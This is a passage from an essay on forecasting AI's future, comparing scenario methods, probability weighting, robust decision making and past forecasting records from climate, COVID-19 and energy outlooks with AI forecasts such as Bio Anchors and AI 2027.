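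In the climate study, weights based on forecasts one month ahead were still useful up to two years ahead. But Europe's seasons repeat, and ten years of data include each month ten times. AI has no comparable cycle, and a model that forecasts well while people carry out most AI research may do badly once AI systems take over that work. Updating the weights would help forecasters adapt after such a change, but wouldn't let them identify beforehand which model will forecast well after it.

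The choice of weights can greatly change estimates of long-range risks. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Weighting the groups equally gives about 10%, and every ten percentage points of weight moved from one group to the other changes the result by about two points. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Those answers are better evidence for setting the weights than a general record of accuracy, because the two groups chose the questions for their bearing on the long-range disagreement. But a few answers could only adjust the forecaster's initial weights, which would still be a matter of judgement.

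## The case for leaving scenarios without probabilities

If the weights on long-range scenarios are largely a matter of judgement, a forecaster could decline to give any. The OECD and the British government both did so in the AI scenarios they published in 2026.

Hobbs and colleagues, who wrote the OECD's scenarios, think AI's future is too uncertain for anyone to assign likelihoods accurately. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030. The British team put likelihoods "outside the scope" of *AI Scenarios 2030*. By their definitions, more data or calculated probabilities can settle a risk but not an uncertainty.

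### Why scenario writers omit the weights

A forecaster who gives a precise probability can appear to know more than anyone does. Giving fast progress 20% seems to rule out 15% and 25%, yet there are no earlier AI transitions to check the number against. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a forecast. For example, a news site presented the LEAP survey's 23% as the odds of rapid progress, when it was a forecast of votes.

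Probabilities are also unhelpful for choices that the reader has yet to make. A minister learns nothing useful from being told that there is a 30% chance the ministry will expand retraining. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends keeping users' own decisions out of the scenarios, so that users can try each option under each scenario. It would treat decisions by people the users can't influence like any other uncertain event. A British minister can't decide whether American companies race one another, so this argument applies to only some of the probabilities.

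People may also change their behaviour because of a forecast. If students believe that AI will replace programmers, fewer may study computing, and programmers may become scarce. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such reactions largely unpredictable.

Another argument is that unweighted scenarios may widen people's thinking. A planning team that sees weights of 70%, 25% and 5% may prepare for the first scenario and ignore the others. The Centre for Future Generations chose its AI scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, and the British team wanted theirs to make policymakers question their assumptions. The argument seems to support studying every scenario before seeing any weights, but not withholding the weights altogether.

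There is also a technical obstacle to assigning probabilities to the British scenarios. Their authors say the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so they don't form a partition.

Both reports still judge how likely some outcomes are. The British team expects AI to keep improving and the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. Hobbs and colleagues report that the performance their experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Their conclusion that the evidence can't rule out any scenario is much weaker, because it would be equally true of a scenario with a 2% chance and one with a 60% chance, and a minister deciding how much to spend needs to know which it is.

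An unweighted list also doesn't show how new evidence has changed the likelihood of each scenario. The OECD paper used information available up to October 2025. In its scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the length of tasks public models can do had reached 27 hours, more than three working days, so on software tasks AI had probably already passed the level that scenario describes for 2030.

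### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers had the same argument a quarter of a century ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published *Emissions Scenarios*, a special report with 40 scenarios for the coming century. Six modelling teams produced them from four storylines. None included new climate policies, and the IPCC described them all as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

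Carbon dioxide emissions rose fivefold by 2100 in some of the scenarios and fell below their starting level in others (O'Neill 2003, *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*). From 35 of the scenarios and a range of climate models, the IPCC estimated warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C over the century. A city planning its flood defences couldn't tell from this range whether 5.8°C had a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

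The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that experts should supply probabilities, because users would otherwise make up their own. Webster and colleagues agreed, and said the real question was who would assign probabilities and when. They preferred experts in decision analysis, who have methods for controlling known biases.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the special report, replied that assigning probabilities to the scenarios was neither appropriate nor feasible, because experts would need probabilities for population, economic growth, technology, farming and diets, and for how these affect one another. O'Neill reports that they feared the "dismissal of uncertainty in favour of spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion". They urged researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001, *Identifying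 dangers in an uncertain climate*).

Schneider soon proved right about the users. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated probabilities for global warming by giving each of the IPCC's scenarios the same weight. As with AI scenarios, the probabilities that equal weighting produces depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC sorted its four storylines into six groups, because one storyline, A1, had three versions with different energy technologies. A1 gets 25% if the storylines are weighted equally and 50% if the groups are, though nobody had argued for either figure.

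The reply by Grübler and Nakicenovic is a good warning against careless expert estimates, but it doesn't show that users can do better on their own. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out both positions and described the weighting of futures as "a matter of considerable debate".

O'Neill proposed a compromise in which experts give probabilities within each storyline but not for the storylines themselves. Economic growth, for example, is easier to forecast within a storyline where trade barriers fall than when nobody knows whether they will rise or fall. Readers who need an unconditional forecast can assign their own weights to the storylines.

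Leaving out the probabilities matters more when the conditional forecasts differ widely. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so any set of weights gives a similar answer. The ministry's estimate of the chance of high unemployment ranges from 5% with slow progress to 40% with fast progress, so without weights its overall forecast could be almost anything in between.

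### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate modellers later replaced the IPCC's 40 scenarios with a few standard pathways for greenhouse gases. RCP8.5, the highest of the original four, describes a future without new climate policy, in which a large population burns a lot of coal. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre.

RCP8.5 had no official probability either, but many studies and news reports presented it as "business as usual", a label commentators had already used for the most fossil-intensive of the earlier scenarios. The label can mean either a future without new climate policy, which researchers need as a baseline for measuring what policies achieve, or the future to expect if nothing unusual happens. RCP8.5 fits the first meaning, but many readers assumed the second. A high pathway is also useful to modellers because its effects stand out clearly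 from natural variations in the weather.

Critics of RCP8.5 objected that the world was unlikely to burn as much coal as the scenario assumed, and that studies of it made severe impacts look like the default. Defenders considered the scenario a useful test of what might go wrong, partly because warming could itself release more carbon than the models assume.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* gives rough probabilities for these scenarios. It uses models of the economy and energy use to simulate many possible emissions paths, then compares them with the emissions that each climate pathway implies. The results suggest that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely in the second half of this century. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence and colleagues at Deltares and the RAND Corporation (2020) opposed relying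 on such probabilities to assess climate risk.

The US program's reasoning helps because the right use of a high pathway depends on who is deciding. A port manager can't affect global emissions and may reasonably ignore the highest pathways if governments would probably act before emissions got that far. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't ignore them for that reason, because it would be assuming strict climate policy in order to conclude that strict policy is unnecessary.

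The same mistake is possible with AI. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a low probability because governments will probably regulate AI, a government can't use that number as a reason not to regulate.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, describe a way to choose policies when people can't agree on the probabilities. In the usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", experts first agree on probabilities and then look for the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision making starts with the policies:

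1. Analysts list the policies that the government could adopt.
2. They use a computer model to create a large number of plausible futures, each based on a different guess about how the world works, and calculate how each policy performs in each future.
3. They look for a policy that does well compared with the others across most of these futures.
4. They find the futures in which that policy does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
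5. They look for inexpensive changes that would protect the policy in those futures, and test it again.
6. They calculate how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues describe one study of climate policy in which the choice of near-term emissions cuts depended mainly on the probabilities of very large climate damages and of a highly variable climate. People who disagreed about everything else in the study could still have agreed on a policy.

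### A choice between three AI policies

Suppose the ministry is deciding how to prepare for job losses from AI. It can wait, set up a small retraining scheme that it can expand later, or build a full scheme now. The table gives each policy's total cost to the country in billions, including the cost of unemployment, with regrets in brackets. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy for that scenario.

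| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 4 (1) | 20 (14) | 14 |
| Small scheme | 2 (2) | 3 (0) | 9 (3) | 3 |
| Full scheme | 6 (6) | 5 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 |

The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the small scheme, which in every scenario costs at most 3 billion more than the best choice.

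The ministry can then ask which probabilities would lead to the same choice. Write t for the probability of steady progress and f for that of fast progress, which leaves 1 − t − f for slow progress. The small scheme has a lower expected cost than waiting if

3t + 13f > 2

and a lower expected cost than the full scheme if

2t + 7f < 4

If steady progress has a 50% chance, both conditions hold for any f between about 4% and 43%. If f is between 15.4% and 40%, they hold however the forecaster divides the rest between slow and steady progress. With the ministry's original weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the expected cost is 3.9 billion for the small scheme, 5.5 billion for the full scheme and 6 billion for waiting. Two advisers who put fast progress at 16% and 39% would both recommend the small scheme.

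The small scheme's weakness is its cost when progress is fast. Suppose the ministry could sign contracts with training colleges in advance. This would add 0.2 billion to the cost in the slow and steady scenarios but save 2 billion in the fast one. The contracts would lower the largest regret from 3 billion to 2.2 billion. They would also lower the expected cost if the chance of fast progress is above about 9%.

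### Whether these methods avoid probabilities

Suppose we add a fourth scenario to the original table, and in it AI takes over most office work within a few years. Waiting would then cost 60 billion, the small scheme 30 billion and the full scheme 15 billion. The small scheme's largest regret rises from 3 to 15 billion, while the full scheme's stays at 6 billion. The full scheme is now the minimax regret choice, even if the new scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

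If the original scenarios keep their proportions, the full scheme has the lower expected cost only when the new scenario's probability is above 9.6%. For this choice, including the scenario is therefore equivalent to giving it a probability of about 10% or more, and leaving it out is equivalent to giving it zero.

The rule's choice also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the ministry adds a basic income that would cost 12, 9 and 1 billion in the three original scenarios. The rule rejects it because its largest regret is 12 billion. But it lowers the best possible cost under fast progress to 1 billion, which raises the small scheme's regret there to 8 billion. The rule now selects the full scheme, whose largest regret is still 6 billion. If the ministry ranked policies by expected cost, adding a rejected policy would never change the order of the others.

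Someone always has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. The IPCC left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care used only the three British AI scenarios with the most capable AI, because it wanted to know how the health system should use advanced AI rather than whether such AI would exist. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the tests couldn't show whether the department's plans would waste money if progress slowed.

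Lempert and colleagues say their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, predict-then-act, and that critics should ask which plausible models, inputs and policies the analysts have neglected. They also think predict-then-act is probably more useful when the science is well understood or there are few ways to hedge.

Robust decision making reduces the number of probabilities that people have to agree on. The ministry doesn't need an exact probability for the collapse of office work, only a view on whether it is above or below about 10%. This is useful when estimates differ widely, but much less so when they fall on both sides of the threshold. The method also doesn't produce a forecast, so a pension fund can't use it to estimate the chance of high unemployment in 2035.

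### Ranges of probability

A forecaster who finds 20% too precise can give fast progress a range, such as 10% to 30%. Philosophers and statisticians call such ranges imprecise probabilities. Each value in the range produces an ordinary scenario mixture. If steady progress stays at 50% and slow progress gets the rest, the ministry's estimated chance of high unemployment is between 11% and 18%.

A decision is straightforward if the same policy is best for every value in the range. The small scheme has the lowest expected cost for every value from 10% to 30%, so the ministry can choose it without settling on a single value.

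The choice is harder if the range crosses a threshold, because it then depends on the ministry's decision rule, which the range doesn't determine. Suppose steady progress has a 30% chance and fast progress a 30% to 60% chance. The small scheme's expected cost then runs from 4.4 to 6.5 billion, while the full scheme's is 5.7 billion throughout. A ministry that wants the lowest worst-case expected cost would choose the full scheme. One that wants to limit its regret would choose the small scheme, which costs at most 0.8 billion more than the full scheme and can cost 1.3 billion less.

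The ends of a range are also precise numbers, and a forecaster who doubts a probability of 20% may have no better reason to choose 10% and 30%. A range from 0% to 100% avoids that problem, but the overall forecast could then fall anywhere between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Even so, giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number and more useful than giving none.

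### Scenarios with early signs

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock have argued for combining scenarios with forecasts of nearer events that would suggest which scenario is unfolding. The British team similarly asks policymakers what they would need to monitor to know which future is approaching.

Suppose the sign the ministry chooses is a fall of at least a third in graduate hiring by the end of 2028. Its forecaster gives the fall a 5% chance if AI progress is slow, 20% if it is steady and 60% if it is fast. In making these estimates, the forecaster has to allow for a recession, which could cause the same fall without AI.

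The ministry can learn from this sign without agreeing on weights. If hiring falls that much, the odds of fast progress relative to steady progress triple, whatever they were before. Someone who started with weights of 30%, 50% and 20% would have put the probability of the fall at 23.5%, and would now put the probability of fast progress at about 51%.

The ministry can also use the sign to decide when to change policy. With those new probabilities, the full scheme has an expected cost of 5.6 billion and the small scheme 6 billion, if the costs in the table still apply. If hiring doesn't fall, the small scheme remains the cheapest. The ministry could start the small scheme now and decide in advance to expand it if the sign appears, provided expanding in 2029 would still be early enough to help.

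## How scenario exercises outside AI turned out

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested scenario exercises on experts long before he recommended combining scenarios with forecasts. In his experiments, imagining scenarios made the experts' probabilities worse.

### Tetlock's experiments

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on nearly twenty years of experts' forecasts about politics and economics. For each question, an expert divided the probability among three outcomes, such as low, medium and high economic growth. On average, the experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a probability of one third. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

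Scenario exercises seemed a promising way to make hedgehogs consider more possibilities. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes one about whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's separation. The experts' initial probabilities added up to 100%. They then judged many more specific possibilities, which combined election and referendum results with economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and these probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes.

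According to Econlib (2006), Tetlock ran a similar exercise on Japan's economy, and the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. His explanation is that as the stories become more specific and vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory predicts the same effect, because naming the parts of an event brings more evidence for it to mind. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, more detail made the effect worse, and forecasters raised their probabilities more for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same.

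That imbalance matters because rescaling the answers to total 100% removes the error only if every outcome's probability has grown by the same factor. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying united. After the exercise, the expert's probabilities for the break-up scenarios total 58%, and those for the scenarios in which Canada stays united total 100%. Dividing by 1.58 leaves the break-up at 37%, nearly twice the original figure, though the expert has learned nothing about Canada. If the country stays united, the expert's Brier penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

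When Tetlock's experts saw that their totals were too high, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved theirs towards the probabilities from the exercise. Collins reports that this shift reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited, and it covers only two subjects. Quebec's voters rejected separation in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a slightly different vote could have made the inflated probabilities look accurate. The totals above 100% are stronger evidence, because they were wrong whatever happened.

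Tetlock also took part in a much larger test, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the tournament's first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive no training, scenario training or probability training, and scored their forecasts on 85 questions about world events. Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that total more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

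The published results cover people working alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people working in teams, at three stages of each question. The simple average of the Brier scores is 0.36 without training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training, so scenario training helped slightly and probability training helped more. (For a yes-or-no question, these scores are double the ones defined earlier, because they count the error on both answers.) The warnings may explain why scenarios did no harm this time. Another possible reason is that the trainees learned a general method, whereas Tetlock's experts had to work through a long list of stories about the question they were forecasting.

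### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, used scenarios as assumptions for computer models. Its record is useful for judging conditional forecasts because several teams forecast the same outcomes under the same assumptions.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assess the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set two values for each, which gave four scenarios. Four to nine teams then used their own models to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

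For each scenario, the hub combined the teams' projections in an equally weighted linear pool. From the fourth round, it left out the highest and lowest of the models' cumulative probabilities at each value, which made the pool's ranges somewhat narrower. It preferred a linear pool because it regarded the models as different hypotheses about the epidemic rather than imperfect measurements of one distribution. The hub did not average across scenarios, so we can't learn from its record whether anyone could have weighted the scenarios well.

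A scenario's assumptions might not come true, and even if they did, the model's projection could be wrong.

Howerton and colleagues had the data to check 19 of the assumptions that the hub had varied. In 14 cases, the true value lay between the hub's low and high values. An assumption that changed week by week counted if the true value was in that range for at least half the period. All five misses were among the 11 assumptions about vaccine uptake. The other eight assumptions, about the properties of variants and the waning of immunity, were all in range, judging by most later estimates. The organisers seem to have found people's decisions harder to anticipate than the biology of a virus they already knew about.

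New variants that the scenarios had not anticipated were a bigger problem, invalidating the scenarios in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The hub took about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, and it cancelled one further round because the Omicron variant emerged before release.

From the thirteenth round, the hub's scenarios included possible future variants that could evade immunity. The teams could then model the effects of a new variant without knowing which one would come, which partly solves the problem that a catch-all scenario doesn't specify what happens. Howerton and colleagues count these later scenarios as valid throughout. But they had no data on how well the new variants evaded immunity, so the scenarios count as valid partly because of how validity was defined.

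To measure the models' own errors, Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios closest to what happened, and only until an unanticipated variant became dominant. This left 31% of the scenario-week combinations. The table shows how often the outcome fell within a 95% range and how the pool's penalty compared with those of two alternatives. The penalty is the weighted interval score, which rises as a forecast's ranges widen and as outcomes fall further outside them.

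| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the pool's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes within the median single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Pool's penalty, relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Pool's penalty, relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The pool was much more reliable than a typical single model. In 42 comparisons, covering three outcomes in each of 14 rounds, it came first 19 times and in the top three 39 times. It also outperformed a combination that used the median of the models' percentiles. The forecasts made four weeks ahead were more accurate than the pool, but they had more recent data for most of the period.

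The abstract's description of the pool's ranges as "near target levels" seems generous, because outcomes fell outside them about four times as often as they should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, the pool's ranges would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to hit their target, and the median single model's more than 3.5 times as wide. Averaging over models therefore removed much of their overconfidence, but a good deal remained.

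The projections for the Delta variant are the clearest case of models failing even though the scenario assumptions were sound. The hub's range for how easily Delta spread was about right in the sixth and seventh rounds, but the pooled projections missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. In the thirteenth round, small differences in how teams represented fading immunity produced very different projections, even though the average duration of protection was the same.

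For the first Omicron wave, by contrast, the assumptions were right and the projections were very good for three months. The hub had early data from South Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

An accurate projection doesn't prove that both the scenario and the model were right. A scenario with too few vaccinations and a model that overestimates their effectiveness could together produce the right number of deaths. In 18 of the 42 comparisons, the projections whose assumptions were closest to reality were not the most accurate. The pool also did poorly at turning points, and correctly identified only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising.

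*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) describes limits to scoring the most realistic scenarios. A strict standard of realism may leave no scenarios to score, and a model that does well in the scenario closest to reality may still do badly in the others. If AI progress to 2030 turns out to be moderate, good forecasts for that scenario would be weak evidence that the same economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario were right.

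### Long-range energy outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has a much longer record. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* describes several scenarios, including a main one that reflects governments' policies and others that assume more ambitious ones. Many investors and governments use the report.

pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of the outlooks since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of solar power. The same study found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so an outlook can be right about the total while being badly wrong about the technology that changes fastest.

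The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the IEA's projections of new solar capacity against the actual figures, and the projections were too low every year from 2002, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey points out that the IEA's main scenario kept annual installations roughly constant. Each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest data but hardly changed the trend after that.

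The outlooks were wrong almost continually, but their record doesn't provide a failure rate for new forecasts because their errors aren't independent. The outlooks cover overlapping years, and one long boom made all of them wrong. Twenty editions that each assume flat installations mostly repeat the same error.

pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the 2018 edition had demand for new solar declining steadily until 2035. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), the IEA later expected a record of nearly 600 gigawatts (GW) of new solar in 2025.

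The 2025 outlook may repeat the pattern. Its two scenarios average 540 and 650 GW of additions a year through 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. If additions grew by only 2% a year from 600 GW, they would average about 670 GW over the next ten years, above both scenarios. Solar could be levelling off this time, since the IEA expects a slowdown in China. But the two scenarios leave little room for continued growth, which has been the usual outcome for decades.

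Other forecasters have made similar errors over much shorter periods. In 2019, the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of new solar in 2021. Its later range for the same year, 160 to 209 GW, was entirely above the first. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the firm's forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or significantly below it.

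The IEA has defended its scenarios by saying they aren't forecasts. Carbon Brief, in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, likewise describes them as different possible futures. A scenario that assumes current policies can't be faulted for not predicting new ones. However, pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complains that critics who get this answer can't check it because they can't see how the model works.

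Rerunning an old model with the true values of its inputs would test the defence. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) explains that Koomey and others have recommended this. If the model then gets solar right, the original assumptions were at fault, but if it still predicts flat installations, the fault lies in the model. Howerton and colleagues suggest the same test for the COVID-19 hub. The IEA repeatedly corrected its starting point but not the trend, which already suggests that unexpected policies were not the only problem.

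The problem goes beyond solar. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) concludes from earlier comparisons with real outcomes that energy economy optimization models have little predictive skill. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that energy scenarios, accurate or not, affect the decisions of governments and investors. For example, a low solar projection might discourage investment in solar factories and so partly cause the low growth it predicted.

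### How far these failures apply to AI

Vivid stories probably inflate probabilities in AI forecasting too, because Tetlock's result is about how people reason. Many people who write or assess AI scenarios are open-minded specialists, the group he found most vulnerable, and most of the scenarios involve large changes. Requiring survey weights to total 100% would hide the inflation without removing it. Researchers could test for this by asking a random half of respondents for the probability of a clearly defined level of AI progress before they read any stories, and the other half afterwards.

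This isn't a reason to give less weight to every dramatic AI scenario, though. In Tetlock's exercise, imagining more change could only make forecasts less accurate, because Canada held together. But solar power grew dramatically, so imagining more change might have improved the IEA's scenarios.

AI forecasts are also likely to have ranges that are too narrow, and the problem may be worse than it was for the hub. The hub's teams had an established theory of how diseases spread, new data every week and horizons of a year or less. AI forecasters who look decades ahead have none of these advantages. The factor of 1.6 comes from one epidemic, so forecasters shouldn't widen AI ranges by exactly that amount, but it is a reason to distrust a single model's range. Pooling models should also help, if the models really differ. The hub combined models from separate teams, whereas the AI Futures Project's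 three methods for forecasting the Automated Coder share many assumptions.

Adding more scenarios doesn't help if they all share the same mistaken assumption. The IEA could have published ten futures with flat solar installations and missed the boom in all of them. The AI Futures Project's forecasts all assume that governments don't slow AI down, and several of the published scenario sets share authors or advisers. Scenario writers can look for such assumptions by listing what all their futures have in common, and can then write a future in which one of those assumptions fails. The hub did something like this when it added a hypothetical variant.

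Solar is a famous example because its growth continued for so long, which means its record doesn't show that AI scenarios are too cautious. A technology whose growth suddenly stalled would suggest that they are not cautious enough. More generally, forecasters should check whether a set of scenarios allows the recent trend to continue as well as to stop.

The reporting of LEAP's vote shares showed that people already confuse projections with forecasts in AI. Scenario writers can reduce this confusion by giving probabilities or saying which assumptions they expect to be false. They can also state in advance what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, they can defend any miss as the IEA did, and nobody learns whether the model or the assumptions need to change.

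AI forecasters can forecast in frequent rounds, as the hub did. Its projections for Delta improved between the seventh and ninth rounds as more information arrived, and LEAP's monthly surveys offer similar chances to learn about AI. This kind of learning works best when the underlying process changes little, which is unlikely for either energy or AI over several decades.

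## How Bio Anchors and AI 2027 compare with events

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report is more than six years old, and *AI 2027* is twenty months old. Neither transformative AI nor an Automated Coder has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast dates yet. But both forecasts depend on assumptions about how fast AI would improve before then, and people have checked many of those assumptions.

### How Bio Anchors works

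Cotra first estimated how many computing operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, then when a company could afford that many, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. As Epoch AI puts it, the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives these weights to six hypotheses about the first quantity and to the possibility that all six are too low. (TAI is transformative AI.)

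| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain as a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large neural network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large neural network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Large neural network with feedback after months or years | 15% |
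| Evolution | Computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution | 10% |

The short, medium and long hypotheses share one formula:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, about ten times her estimate for the human brain. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. N is the number of stretches of that length the model has to learn from, which grows with the size of the network. Cotra was least sure of H, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year has about 32 million seconds, so H accounts for most of the gap between her lowest and highest medians for these hypotheses, about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations.

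Cotra set the weights by starting with the hypotheses that need the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be, though she could see how someone might say one third instead of 80%. She then judged the four hypotheses that need less computation one by one, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution.

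She also used evidence against low values. DeepMind had used about 10²³ operations, at a cost of roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If a similar amount of computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and she accounted for this when choosing their weights.

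The last row of the table is a catch-all for which Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century. Her forecast for 2100 therefore can't exceed 90%. She set aside no similar probability for progress much faster than she assumed.

For the second half of the calculation, Cotra used single best guesses instead of probability distributions. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. Under these assumptions, the chance that a company can afford to train a transformative model is about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050, with a median in the early 2050s.

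### Growth was faster than Cotra assumed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) attributes the late date mostly to underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. The key quantity is effective computation, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but did not account for longer training runs. Their largest error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

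The 3.6 figure may not be exact, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth in raw computation. Crox compares growth of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model, an even larger gap.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If effective computation grows at a constant rate from the start of that year, it reaches various requirements in these years:

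| Operations required | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| 10³⁵ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |

(Cotra's own dates are later because growth in her model slows when spending reaches its ceiling.)

If a forecaster gives each requirement a probability of one third, the chance of reaching the requirement by the start of 2035 is 33% with 3.6-fold growth and 100% with 10.7-fold growth. A forecaster who thought the two growth rates equally likely would put the chance at 67%, twice the figure for the slower rate alone. Reweighting the requirements can't substitute for considering both growth rates, because a mistake about growth moves every date in the column.

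Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made much the same criticism in 2022. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs as fixed numbers. His own version had a median of 2036. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with a distribution for each input, might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

Asking good forecasters for the inputs wouldn't necessarily have helped. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median forecast was that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed. But their forecasts for spending and chip prices more than cancelled this out, so with their inputs the model gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

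### How the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative task that nobody has yet trained a model to do.

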